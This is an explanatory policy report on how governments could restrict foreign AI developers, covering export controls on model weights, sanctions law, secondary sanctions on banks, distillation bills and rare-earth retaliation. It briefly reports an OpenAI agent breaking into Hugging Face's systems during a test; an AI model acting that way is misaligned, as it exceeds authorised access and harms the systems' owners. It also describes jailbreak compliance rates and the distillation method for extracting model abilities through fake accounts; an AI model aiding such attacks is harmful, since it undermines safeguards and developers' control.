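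The rule required a licence to send such weights to any country, but exempted companies from close allies. Officials would normally refuse a licence for anywhere else. According to the text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), the rule also covered weights that foreigners had produced outside the United States if they had trained the model on chips subject to US export law. On paper, the invented lab would therefore have needed American permission to send a sufficiently large model to a customer in another country.

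According to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), the control did not apply to published weights, so a developer could avoid it by publishing its model. The control also exempted any closed model trained with less computation than the largest published one. If Moonshot had published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, for example, an American company could have exported a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 without a licence. Controlling the closed model would have achieved little when one trained with more computation was freely available, but the exemption also allowed a foreign developer to loosen an American control by publishing a model.

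BIS deliberately exempted published weights because it judged that the economic and social benefits of publishing them without a licence "currently outweigh the risks". *The open weight paradox*, which quotes this judgement, calls the control largely symbolic. When BIS issued the rule, it thought that no existing model met the criteria, though it expected some to do so soon.

The guidelines were much stricter about unpublished weights. Approved data centres abroad had to limit how fast data could leave any system that gave access to controlled weights. If someone could copy the weights out within six months, the centre had to restrict access to a narrow, carefully reviewed interface. Copying a one-terabyte model in six months requires about 63 kilobytes a second, roughly the speed of an early home broadband connection. Yet the guidelines also stated that nothing in them prevented a developer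 from intentionally publishing the weights.

Companies never had to comply with the control, because the Trump administration abandoned the Diffusion Rule in May 2025. The rule's text stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule on rented computing deleted most of it, including classification 4E091. By then the government had restricted two of Anthropic's models without using the control, which was possible because Anthropic had kept their weights private and could cut off its customers' access.

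### Sanctions law and informational materials

American law would make some of these bans difficult. Most US sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the president restrict dealings with foreigners after declaring an emergency. Congress exempted informational materials in 1988 and widened the exemption in 1994. The president cannot use IEEPA to regulate or prohibit, even indirectly, the import or export of information in any format, whether or not anyone pays for it. The law's examples include publications, films, artworks and CD-ROMs.

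No court appears to have decided whether model weights are informational materials. A developer could reasonably argue that a published file of numbers is information and that the exemption covers any medium. The government could reasonably reply that people download weights to make a machine work, not to read them. In 2020 two federal judges blocked restrictions on TikTok partly because of the exemption, but they were considering the videos and other material people shared through the app, not its code.

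The exemption would probably protect downloading a model's weights more than paying its developer to run it. The Treasury interprets the exemption as covering works that already exist when a transaction takes place, but not services that create new ones. An American company that paid Moonshot to run Kimi for its customers would have a weak claim, because a chatbot's answers don't exist until users ask for them. A company that ran the already published weights itself, without paying Moonshot, would have a stronger one. The Treasury also excludes advance payments for unfinished works, so it could stop Americans from financing Moonshot's next model even if they could lawfully download the last one.

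The Commerce Department's powers over technology supply chains also rest on IEEPA, so the draft rules of 2025 would have met the same objection. In 2024 the department used these powers to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling or updating its antivirus software. It did not penalise people who kept the software, which soon lost most of its value because antivirus programs, unlike AI models, need constant updates.

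The exemption binds the president but not Congress, which could override it with a new statute. Hawley's import ban, for example, does not rely on IEEPA. The exemption also does not prevent a procurement ban, because the government can choose what it buys.

### Free speech and code

A new statute would still have to satisfy the First Amendment. A developer in Beijing has no First Amendment rights, but Americans who publish, study or want to receive its work do. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects computer source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A year later, another appeals court accepted that code for unlocking copy-protected DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the government could regulate what the code did.

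Model weights have a weaker claim to protection as speech than source code does. Programmers write source code for each other as well as for machines, whereas a training process produces weights, which hardly anyone can read. Researchers do study weights, though, and a ban on publishing them would interfere with that work. A court might well treat weights as partly speech and ask whether the government had an important reason for the ban unrelated to suppressing ideas.

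The government won a similar argument in January 2025, when the Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market. The court relied on the danger that China could collect data on 170 million American users. That reason would apply to Moonshot's own hosted service, but not to Kimi running on a computer in Ohio, which sends nothing to China unless someone sets it up to.

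The government would need other evidence, such as signs of hidden flaws or missing safeguards. TechRepublic reports that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's refusals. American models complied with 8%. This is evidence against the DeepSeek versions tested, not every Chinese model. Anyone who downloads an American open-weight model can also train it to stop refusing.

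A company that hosts models for paying customers would have a weaker free speech claim than a researcher, since the government routinely regulates commercial services. The company's customers might have a stronger claim than the company if the ban took away something they could not get elsewhere.

### Van Loon v. Treasury

*Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024) concerned software that nobody could withdraw. Tornado Cash is a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain, a public record that thousands of computers maintain jointly. The programs mix deposits of cryptocurrency so that outsiders can't tell who sent money to whom. North Korean hackers used them to launder stolen funds. The Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list in 2022, and six users sued.

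IEEPA lets the Treasury block property in which a foreigner has an interest. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that the Treasury could not use IEEPA to block some of the Tornado Cash programs because they were not property. Their creators had given up the ability to change or delete them and could not stop anyone from using them. The court reasoned that something nobody can own or keep others from using is not property. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025.

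Published weights resemble those programs in that Moonshot cannot recall Kimi K2 or stop people from running it. But each copy of Kimi sits on a computer whose owner can delete it or refuse to share it. Moonshot may also keep some legal rights over the model. RedMonk (2026), a research firm that follows software developers, notes that Moonshot gave Kimi K3 a more restrictive licence than K2. A developer that sets conditions on who may use its model claims at least some power to exclude people, which the Treasury could argue is a property interest. The *Van Loon* argument is therefore strongest for a model whose developer has given up all its rights.

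The ruling offers very little protection to hosting companies, because they own their servers, charge for their service and can switch it off. It also does not prevent the Treasury from sanctioning Moonshot itself and blocking its payments. The ruling mainly helps people who run a freely licensed model and have no dealings with the developer, and they were already the hardest to stop.

### Does publication make denial pointless?

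Critics of a ban argue that it would hurt only the country that imposed it. ChinaTechNews' *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026) points out that developers elsewhere would keep using Chinese models, leaving American researchers at a disadvantage, and that attackers abroad would still have the models while American defenders might not. When an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test in July 2026, Hugging Face responded in part by using a model by Z.AI. A letter Microsoft (2026) published in August argues that open weights increase competition and keep customers from depending on a single supplier.

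These are good objections to a ban by one country. They would be weaker against an agreement that included most large markets, because fewer competitors could legally use the banned models. Attackers could still use them, though, because they would ignore the ban.

Supporters of denial can reply that models become outdated quickly. If Moonshot could train nothing after Kimi K3, existing copies would fall further behind the frontier every month. Companies would gradually replace them, so members would not have to find the copies.

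Whether denying market access can stop a developer's next model depends on where the developer gets its money. Alibaba can pay for its models from its shopping and cloud businesses, so a ban on its AI services would not cut off its training funds. An open-weight developer may already have given up much of its revenue, because its customers can use a cheaper host. Losing access to computing would do more damage. EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot* (2026) reports that the November rule on rented chips may delay Z.AI's next model from November into 2027 and lengthen the time between Moonshot's releases from six months to 12 or more.

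Those forecasts date from the rule's second week, and the labs may find other chips. The effect would also be modest. Slowing releases from every six months to every 12 would raise the average age of a developer's newest model from three months to six. Users of Moonshot's models who did not switch to another Chinese model would be using one about three months older than before.

American companies can also make their own models harder to learn from. Michael Kratsios, a White House official, accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips and distilling American models to build Kimi K3, although Jensen Huang, who then ran Nvidia, disagreed (Stan (2026), in *White House*). In October 2026 Anthropic introduced new defences against distillation that detect bulk attempts to copy a model's abilities and limit or ban the accounts responsible (Zhou). Anthropic reported that, with these defences, outsiders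 could extract 90% to 99% less of its models' reasoning. It urged other companies to adopt similar defences because copiers would otherwise move to the least protected model.

Denying market access is therefore useful if members want to stay ahead of Chinese developers, but much less useful if they fear what a particular model can do. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon can still do so when it is three years old, and by then more people will be able to afford the computers to run it. Members would have to stop the developer before it published such a model, because denying the developer customers afterwards would achieve very little.

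### Why a developer might publish more

Shutting a developer out of paid markets can also make it more willing to publish. Suppose publishing its newest model would cost the invented lab 40% of its revenue, because customers would run the model themselves or go to cheaper hosts. Publishing would also bring benefits such as fame, job applicants and support from its government, which the lab values at $300 million a year. At its original revenue of $1.5 billion, the lab would lose $600 million by publishing, so it keeps the model closed. After members ban the lab and block payments, its revenue falls to $500 million. Publishing would then cost it only $200 million, less than the benefits are worth, so it is better off publishing.

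A shortage of chips also gives a lab reason to publish its model. Serving users takes chips that the lab could use for training, and if it publishes the model, other companies can serve users on their own chips. A lab that uses half of its 32,000 chips to serve customers could free up to 16,000 for its next model. Foreign hosts can also reach customers who would not trust the lab with their data, or whose governments forbid them to pay it.

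Developers' behaviour so far only partly fits this, so exclusion is clearly one influence among several. Of the 96 models that RedMonk tracks, 51% are open in some form, and companies have moved both towards and away from openness. Moonshot tightened its licence when it had a model in high demand, as one would expect of a company with paying customers to protect. Alibaba moved towards more open terms, and OpenAI published a model in 2025 although it faced no exclusion.

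If members fear the lab publishing its weights more than they fear its competition, they may do better to leave it some of its paying customers. They could let it sell a hosted service in their markets as long as it kept the weights of its newest models private and accepted safety tests. If the lab published those weights anyway, it would lose its $1 billion a year from member states and 40% of its other revenue, a total of $1.2 billion a year. As long as it kept them private, members could still switch off the service.

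## Secondary sanctions on banks, and a US bill aimed at AI intermediaries

The hypothetical lab pays $876 million a year for its rented chips. If the cloud company is in another country, a bank has to move that money across a border. At an assumed fee of 0.5%, the bank would earn about $4.4 million a year. This business may be legal in the bank's own country, but members of an AI agreement could threaten to close their markets to the bank if it takes it. The United States has made this threat to foreign banks over Iran and Russia. Two bills in Congress would also penalise intermediaries who sell barred companies access to American AI models.

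### A bank's choice

Foreign banks generally settle dollar payments through an account at a bank in the United States, called a correspondent account. When a Turkish importer pays a Korean supplier in dollars, the money usually moves from one such account in New York to another. To impose a secondary sanction, the US Treasury orders American banks to close a foreign bank's accounts or restrict their use. The foreign bank then loses its dollar business with all its customers, most of whom have no connection to the original target of the sanctions.

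Suppose a bank earns $5 million a year from the target and $400 million from customers who need dollar accounts. Let *p* be the probability that the Treasury cuts it off in a given year because of the target. The bank gains by keeping the target as a customer only if:

$5 million > *p* × $400 million

That requires *p* to be below 1.25%, or below about 0.4% if the bank expects to stay cut off for three years. The Treasury can therefore change the behaviour of many banks by punishing very few.

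Banks often go further than the law requires. If checking a customer for hidden links to the target costs $5,000, and the customer brings in $2,000 a year, the bank will close the account without checking. These closures add to the pressure on the target's country, but they also stop payments for lawful goods such as medicines.

The threat is weak against a bank that doesn't need dollars. A bank that earned $5 million from the target and $2 million from dollar business would keep the target as a customer even if it were certain to lose its American accounts. A government can also give the trade to a state-owned bank with no dollar business and cover its losses, which keeps the country's larger banks out of danger. If the bank in the example could move half of its dollar business into yuan, it would have only $200 million at stake and could accept a 2.5% risk of losing it. Alternatively, once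 other banks have left, the target might offer five times the old fees, and $25 million would justify a risk of up to 6.25%.

The Treasury also has to be willing to carry out the threat. Cutting off one of China's largest banks would disrupt payments for thousands of American companies. In 2012 the Treasury cut off the Bank of Kunlun, a small Chinese bank that handled payments for Iran, and left the largest banks alone. Kunlun had so little dollar business that it carried on for years. It reduced its Iranian business in 2018, presumably because its owner, the state oil company CNPC, had more to lose by then.

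### Iran from 2010

In July 2010 a US law let the Treasury close the American accounts of foreign banks that knowingly handled significant business for blacklisted Iranian banks. At the end of 2011 another law extended this penalty to banks that settled oil payments with Iran's central bank. A country could exempt its banks by buying significantly less Iranian oil, and had to keep reducing its purchases to renew the exemption every 180 days. China, India, Japan, South Korea and Turkey all obtained exemptions. From February 2013, buyers also had to keep Iran's earnings in local accounts, which Iran could use for little except buying local goods.

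Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to about 1.1 million in 2013. Secondary sanctions contributed to the fall, but the EU's own embargo probably explains over a third of it. The EU had been buying roughly half a million barrels a day and stopped in July 2012.

In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme, and most of the sanctions ended in January 2016. The loss of oil income very likely helped bring about the agreement. So did a concession by the United States, which accepted that Iran could keep enriching some uranium after years of insisting that it stop.

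President Trump withdrew the US from the agreement in May 2018, although international inspectors had found that Iran was keeping within its limits, and he reimposed the sanctions that August and November. Iran's oil exports, which had recovered to about 2.5 million barrels a day, were below 500,000 by late 2019. This is better evidence of what secondary sanctions can do than the earlier fall, because this time the EU, China and Russia all opposed them. But instead of giving way, Iran began to exceed the agreement's limits in 2019, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade. A government considering whether to join an AI agreement in return for sanctions relief would remember that Iran complied and lost the relief anyway.

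Exports then recovered to roughly 1.5 million barrels a day by 2024, about 90% of which went to China. The main buyers were small private refineries in Shandong province. They sell fuel inside China, have no American business and can pay in yuan through small banks. Shippers turned off tankers' tracking devices, transferred the oil between ships and relabelled much of it as Malaysian. China's large state oil companies, which do have business abroad, mostly avoided buying the oil.

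The Chinese refineries demanded a discount for buying sanctioned oil. At an assumed $5 a barrel, the discount on 1.5 million barrels a day would cost Iran about $2.7 billion a year. By 2024 the sanctions were working more like a tax Iran could afford than a ban on its oil sales.

### Europe's attempt to protect its companies

The EU adopted a blocking statute against this kind of pressure in 1996 and updated it in August 2018 to cover the renewed Iran sanctions. The statute forbids European companies to comply with the American laws it lists unless the European Commission gives permission, and it lets them sue for losses those laws cause.

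The statute had little effect. The French oil company Total left a large Iranian gas project in August 2018, and the shipping company Maersk and the carmaker Daimler also pulled back. Companies risked their American business by staying, and they could say they were leaving because Iran was no longer profitable. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case between Iran's Bank Melli and Telekom Deutschland, which had cancelled the bank's phone and internet contracts. The court held that a company may end a contract without giving a reason, but must prove it was not obeying the American law if the evidence suggests it was. The court also allowed judges to consider how much the company would lose by staying, which makes the statute harder to enforce against the companies most exposed to American sanctions.

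In January 2019 France, Germany and Britain set up a company called INSTEX to match debts from trade with Iran, so that no money had to cross Iran's border. A European importer of Iranian pistachios, for example, would pay a German maker of medicines, and in Iran the buyer of the medicines would pay the pistachio grower. INSTEX completed one transaction, for medical goods, in March 2020, and its shareholders closed it in 2023.

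INSTEX had no dollar business to lose, but most of its potential users did. Europe also bought so little from Iran after the oil trade stopped that there were few debts to offset against each other, and the European governments blamed Iran for refusing further deals. The refineries in Shandong did better because the buyer, the bank and the oil company's customers were not vulnerable to the American threat. A payment channel could rescue an offshore developer only if the cloud company receiving the money were not vulnerable either.

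### Russia after December 2023

Russia's trade with Turkey, Central Asia and China grew quickly after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and the goods included electronics for weapons. On 22 December 2023 President Biden signed an order that let the Treasury cut off foreign banks for significant transactions involving Russia's military industry. Unlike the 2010 law on Iran, the order applied even if a bank did not know that a transaction involved the sanctioned activity. In June 2024 the Treasury extended the definition of military industry to nearly everyone on its main Russian blacklist, including the country's largest banks.

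Foreign banks reacted within weeks. Turkish banks closed Russian companies' accounts or delayed their payments, and Turkey's exports to Russia in early 2024 were about a third lower than a year before. Over the whole of 2024, those exports fell by about a fifth, from $10.9 billion to $8.6 billion. Banks in Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan also began to question or refuse Russian payments. Zhejiang Chouzhou Commercial Bank, a regional Chinese bank that many Russian importers used, stopped serving them in February. Chinese exports to Russia fell by about 16% in the year to March 2024.

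China's trade with Russia then recovered. Its exports there were about $115 billion in 2024, about 4% more than in 2023, when they had grown by 47%. The order may have ended the boom, but Russia had also filled many of the gaps that Western companies left, and its high interest rates discouraged buyers.

Traders found several ways to pay. Some used small Chinese banks near the border, or the Shanghai branch of the Russian bank VTB. Others avoided direct payments between buyer and seller by using agents in third countries, whose commissions press reports put at about 1% to 5% or more. Companies also bartered goods, offset debts against each other and used cryptocurrency, including a rouble-backed token issued by a Kyrgyz company. In January 2025 the Treasury blacklisted a Kyrgyz bank, Keremet, which it accused of helping a Russian state bank to evade sanctions. Such blacklistings were rare,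 and most of the change came from banks that the Treasury never blacklisted.

A 5% commission matters to a trader who earns an 8% margin, but it would matter much less to the hypothetical lab, which could pay it and still rent about 47,600 chips instead of 50,000. If members want to keep the lab below a training limit, financial sanctions have to stop its payments altogether, and sanctions did not stop all of Iran's or Russia's trade.

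### How often sanctions succeed

In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), the best-known study of sanctions, Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues examined 204 episodes since the First World War and judged 34% of them at least partly successful. They scored each episode from 1 to 4 on how far the target did what the sanctions were meant to achieve, and again on how much the sanctions contributed, then counted it as a success if the two scores multiplied to 9 or more. Sanctions succeeded about half the time when the goal was a modest change, and roughly 20% to 30% of the time when it was a major one. Persuading a government to give up a lead in AI would surely be a major change.

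Small differences in judgement can reverse a result. Suppose two researchers score Iran's 2015 nuclear agreement, and both give the outcome a 3. If one thinks the sanctions contributed substantially and scores their contribution as 3, the product is 9 and the case counts as a success. If the other gives more credit to American concessions and scores the sanctions' contribution as 2, the product is 6 and the case counts as a failure.

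In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), Robert Pape reviewed the 40 successes in an earlier edition and accepted only five. He argued that force had decided 18 of the others, eight showed no evidence that the target had conceded, six were ordinary trade disputes, and three were impossible to judge. Kimberly Elliott, one of the original researchers, replied that Pape asked too much by counting only cases in which sanctions worked without help. Governments normally combine sanctions with other pressure, as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would. It is fairer to ask whether sanctions add anything to that pressure, but counting successes is a poor way to find out.

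The counts also leave out many threats that worked, because a target that gives in early never faces sanctions. Daniel Drezner has argued that this makes sanctions look less effective than they are. The same applies to secondary sanctions, which mainly affect banks that quietly drop a customer.

Studies have reached different conclusions about whether international backing helps sanctions succeed. Hufbauer and colleagues found no clear benefit from a larger coalition, possibly because governments look for partners in the hardest cases and because each new partner gives the target another place to evade the sanctions. Drezner found in 2000 that coalitions did better with the support of an international organisation, which helps to stop members from abandoning the sanctions. In 2009 Bapat and Morgan used a larger dataset, which included threats of sanctions, and found that sanctions by several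 countries succeeded more often than sanctions by one. An AI agreement with its own inspectors and penalties for members that stop enforcing would more closely resemble the coalitions that did well. However, few of the sanctions in these datasets threatened third parties, so the datasets provide little direct evidence on secondary sanctions.

### May a state punish foreigners for dealings abroad?

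International law lets a state regulate what happens on its territory and what its own nationals do elsewhere. It also allows some regulation of acts abroad that cause serious harm at home or threaten the state's security. Suppose a Kenyan bank carries the lab's payments to a Malaysian data centre. If a member state made this a crime and had the banker arrested while on holiday, Kenya could object that nothing in the deal involved that state. The EU has made this objection to American sanctions since 1996, and its blocking statute describes applying the laws it lists extraterritorially as a violation of international law.

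The usual reply is that secondary sanctions only set conditions for entering the member's own market. The Kenyan bank remains free to choose the lab over that market, so the sanctions do not regulate it. The International Court of Justice held in 1986 that a state need not continue trading with another unless a treaty or another specific duty requires it.

This is a good defence of closing a correspondent account but a poor defence of prosecuting people. It also relies on a somewhat formal idea of freedom, because a bank that would lose $400 million by disobeying has no real choice. But if the size of the loss were enough to make the measure wrong, every large market would have a duty to stay open to companies that undermine its security, and few governments would accept that duty themselves. The EU now has similar measures. In 2025 it barred its companies from dealing with two small Chinese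 banks that it accused of helping Russia.

The United States has a further argument for applying its law if the Kenyan bank pays in dollars, because the money probably passes through New York, where American law plainly applies. BNP Paribas, a French bank, pleaded guilty in 2014 and agreed to pay almost $9 billion for moving money through the United States for Sudanese, Iranian and Cuban clients. Critics consider a few seconds in a New York account a thin connection, but the bank chose to use that account.

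Treaties can limit this freedom. After the sanctions returned in 2018, Iran sued the United States under their 1955 treaty of friendship, and the court ordered the United States to remove obstacles to trade in medicines, food and aircraft safety parts. The United States responded by ending the treaty. Members of an AI agreement would need to check their trade and investment treaties before threatening sanctions.

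### Copying a model through its answers

An offshore developer can also use intermediaries to reach members' models, perhaps to copy them through distillation. The developer writes a large set of questions, such as programming problems, and sends them to a stronger model, known as the teacher. It keeps the good answers and trains its own model, the student, to produce similar ones. The student picks up much of the teacher's skill in those areas without the trial and error the teacher needed. The developer never sees the teacher's weights, and it still needs chips for training.

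Companies routinely use distillation to make small, cheap versions of their own models. The dispute is over developers that use it to copy someone else's model without permission. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that about 24,000 fake accounts had exchanged 16 million messages with its Claude models, according to Huxiu's *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026). That averages about 670 exchanges per account, no more than a busy programmer might send in a few weeks. Anthropic also described a single reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fake accounts at once and hid the copying among other customers' requests.

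The US government has taken up the complaint. The White House accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model in connection with Kimi K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). Johnson adds that who ultimately owns the data in AI systems is a fraught question, and the American companies did train their own models on other people's writing. In September, three US security agencies warned of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" distillation (Kelley, 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*).

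So far the companies' own defences have done more than the law. According to Zhou, Anthropic now restricts users from editing a conversation's history, which could draw out the model's reasoning, and keeps its older models from reaching the newer ones. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), citing one unnamed source, reports that Z.AI missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters, partly because such defences had become more effective. Three days earlier Z.AI had released a smaller model that it said could match others of two to three trillion parameters, so the defences do not seem to have stopped its progress.

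If better defences halved the rate at which knowledge spreads, then under Gan's equation a follower whose own research runs at two thirds of the leader's pace would settle about 6.3 months behind instead of 3.1. Defences would probably achieve less than this, because knowledge also spreads through published papers, open models and people who change jobs.

### The BLADE Act

A U.S. Senate bill, the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (BLADE Act), would punish foreign companies that copy closed American models and some of the intermediaries that sell them access. It defines a "model extraction attack" as taking a model's capabilities without authorisation, in order to build or improve another model, by getting round access controls, using false credentials or breaking the owner's terms of service. Officials could infer that purpose from patterns of use, such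 as many accounts asking about the same skill while a rival model is in development.

The bill gives the Commerce Department 180 days to identify the "persons of concern" who have made such attacks or who run networks of fraudulent accounts. A foreigner is a person of concern in any of three situations:

- It is located or headquartered in China or Russia, or has its ultimate parent there. Commerce could add other countries under a US arms embargo.
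- It acts under the direction or control of such a company.
- It carries out or attempts an extraction attack itself, wherever it is.

Those it identified would face two penalties. Commerce would have to add attackers and the account sellers that had helped them to the Entity List within 210 days of enactment, along with any subsidiaries in which they held at least a 50% stake. The president would also have to freeze the property of everyone identified and forbid Americans to deal with them. The bill makes exceptions for food, medicine, humanitarian aid and US intelligence work, and the president could waive either penalty by certifying to Congress that the waiver was in the national interest.

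An account seller, which the bill calls a "fraudulent account network provider", is any foreigner who knowingly supplies an account that lets a person of concern use a closed American model despite being barred by the owner's location rules. A service does not count merely because it disguises people's location so that they can use the internet for free expression. A VPN company that helps people in Beijing read foreign news would therefore be safe, but it would lose this protection if it also sold them ready-made Claude accounts.

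Three hypothetical sellers show how the definitions fit together. The first is a person of concern because it is in Shenzhen, and the president would have to freeze its property even if its only customers were students who wanted help with essays. The second is in Bangkok but buys accounts on the orders of a Chinese lab, so it is also a person of concern. The third, also in Bangkok, works independently and sells accounts to anyone. It is an account seller under the definitions, but it is not a person of concern unless it copies models itself. The penalties apply only to persons of concern, so they apparently wouldn't apply to this seller. Congress could close this gap by adding account sellers to the definition of a person of concern.

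The bill defines an extraction attack very broadly. A Brazilian graduate student who trained a small model on ChatGPT's answers in breach of OpenAI's terms would be committing one, and if Commerce identified the student, the freeze would be mandatory. A company could also widen the offence by rewriting its terms. Much of the evidence would come from American developers, who compete with the companies they accuse. The bill itself does not provide for a hearing before the penalties begin.

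The House version, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, has nearly the same definitions and the same gap, but gives officials more discretion. A committee would decide by majority vote whether to put a company on the Entity List, and could list it only for attacks that took place after Commerce finished its assessment. The president could freeze property but would not have to. The House text therefore offers more to a company willing to stop copying, since its past copying would not put it on the Entity List. The Senate text would be harder for a president to trade away in talks with Beijing.

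Neither text threatens foreign banks with sanctions. A freeze is a primary sanction, which binds Americans, although anyone who caused an American to violate it could also face penalties. A seller that relied on American cloud servers and card payments would be badly hurt. One that took yuan and rented servers in China would lose little, much like the refineries in Shandong. To reach that seller, Congress would have to threaten its bank, as it threatened foreign banks doing business with Iran in 2010, and the threat might not deter a small Chinese bank.

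*The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) supports the House bill because it would give the United States more time to develop its models safely. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank, wants the bill passed with amendments, including one that clearly distinguishes fraudulent copying from the US government's distillation of models it has lawfully bought or licensed.

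Neither bill is law. Senator Bill Hagerty and three colleagues from both parties introduced the BLADE Act as S. 5252 on 5 August 2026, and it went to the Senate Banking Committee (GovInfo's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026)). The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced its bill on 22 April (Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*) by 43 votes to 0 (The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026)). In June Representative Bill Huizenga offered the text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. It does not appear among the amendments the House Rules Committee allowed, and the House passed the defence bill by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July, as MeriTalk reports. Both AI bills will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress acts first. A separate bipartisan bill from October would have the government develop guidance on distillation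 attacks and bring companies together to work on cyber defence (Johnson, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026)).

### Third parties an AI agreement would have to reach

Members that wanted to isolate the hypothetical lab would have to influence many businesses besides banks and account sellers. Some of these businesses need members' markets far more than others do.

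| Third party | What the lab gets from it | What it could lose in member states |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies and data centres | Computing | Its supply of new chips |
| International banks and card networks | Payments | Accounts in members' currencies |
| Freight companies and insurers | Delivery of chips | Ports, customers and reinsurance |
| Large foreign investors | Money to replace lost sales | Investments in members' economies |
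| Account sellers | Access to members' models | Often very little |
| Local banks and power companies | Wages and electricity | Usually nothing directly |

Large investors are probably the most exposed. A Gulf government's investment fund might put $1 billion into the lab while holding hundreds of billions of dollars of shares and property in New York and London. The fund would be easy to find and would have good reason to sell its stake. But freezing a friendly state's fund would frighten other foreign investors, so members might hesitate.

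The local power company is at the other extreme. It supplies the about 50 megawatts that the lab's chips need, but it sells electricity only at home, so it has no accounts abroad to lose. Members could threaten the foreign firms that service its turbines, and there are only a few large firms that do this work. But each further step like this hurts more people who have nothing to do with AI, and the lab could run on solar panels or diesel generators if it had to.

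Account sellers are small, cheap to set up and easy to replace, so members would do better to have their AI companies verify customers than to pursue each seller. Targeting the intermediary directly makes more sense for data centres, which are large, expensive to build and hard to replace. The American rule on rented chips is based on this assumption.

The effect of these sanctions would depend on which countries belong to the agreement. Iran and Russia both relied on China, where buyers and small banks could do without dollars, and China now has laws against complying with foreign sanctions. If China were a member and enforced the rules, an offshore developer's suppliers would risk losing their yuan accounts as well as their dollar ones, and few international banks could operate without access to both currencies. If China stayed outside, suppliers could move their business there, and the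 sanctions would influence only the banks that were already willing to comply.

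## How China and US allies have responded to being cut off

A large country that loses access to chips or AI models can retaliate by withholding goods that the other side's factories need, as China did in 2025. A friendly country is less likely to retaliate, but it may buy elsewhere or build its own technology, which makes later threats to cut it off less effective. Several US allies talked of doing this in June 2026, when an American order cut off their access to Anthropic's two newest models.

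### China's controls on rare earths

The rare-earth dispute followed an American attempt to stop companies on the Entity List from buying restricted goods through unlisted subsidiaries. On 29 September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which took effect at once (Cleary Trade Watch, *BIS Significantly Expands Application of Export Control Restricted Party Lists*, 2025). According to BIS (2025), the rule extends the restrictions to any company in which listed firms together own at least half. If one listed firm owned 30% of a chip designer and another owned 25%, American suppliers would need a licence to sell to the designer.

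Ten days later MOFCOM, China's commerce ministry, announced new controls on rare earths, metals used in small amounts in strong magnets, lasers and chip production. MNI's *MOFCOM Touts 'Stable Supply Chains' After US Affiliate Rule Suspension* describes the controls as a response to the Affiliates Rule. The ministry itself said that foreign buyers had passed Chinese rare earths on to military users, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *China Expands Export Control*. Officials had probably drafted such detailed rules well before 29 September, but the American rule gave them an occasion to publish.

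China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths. Since April 2025 it had required licences to export seven of them and magnets containing them, as Pillsbury's *China Suspends Export Controls Certain Critical Minerals Related Items* explains. The October rules also covered goods made outside China. Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025) notes that China had not done this before and that the rules resemble American export law. Under MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), a foreign company would have needed a Chinese licence to ship certain magnets, or parts containing them, between two foreign countries if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the item's value. It would also have needed a licence if the maker had used certain Chinese technology, whatever the share of Chinese rare earths.

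A Japanese motor that sells for $200 would reach China's 0.1% threshold if it contained 20 cents' worth of Chinese dysprosium, one of the controlled metals. To reach the usual American threshold of 25%, the same motor would need $50 worth of controlled American content. A large machine could escape the Chinese rule more easily than its components. A $200 million chip-printing machine would need $200,000 worth of controlled rare earths to reach 0.1%, but its motors might well exceed the threshold when they crossed a border as spare parts.

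China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) planned to refuse nearly all licences for foreign military users and for companies on its control lists, including any subsidiary they owned at least half of. It would decide case by case on licences for materials used to make advanced chips or to do AI research with potential military uses. Almost any frontier model has potential military uses, so this gave officials wide discretion over AI companies' supplies.

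Each seller would also have had to tell the next buyer what share of an item's value came from Chinese rare earths. A ban on goods designed with uncertified AI would need similar disclosures. Rare earths are easier to check for than AI use, because a laboratory can at least test a magnet for dysprosium.

### What manufacturers lost

China suspended the rules on foreign-made goods before they were due to start on 1 December 2025. Most of the harm to factories came instead from the licences China had required since April. Magnets are a tiny part of the cost of a car, but a factory can't finish the car without them. Ford closed a Chicago plant for about a week in May 2025 because it was short of magnets, and Suzuki halted production of its Swift in Japan. In June the European association of car-parts makers reported that Chinese officials had granted only about a quarter of the hundreds of licences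 its industry had applied for.

A dispute over Nexperia, a Dutch company that makes cheap, simple chips, affected carmakers even faster. Nexperia's Chinese owner, Wingtech, was on the Entity List, so the Affiliates Rule extended its restrictions to Nexperia. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government gave itself the power to block the company's major decisions, because it feared Europe would lose the technology. A Dutch court then suspended the Chinese chief executive. American officials had earlier told the Dutch that Nexperia would probably have to replace him to get an exemption from the rule.

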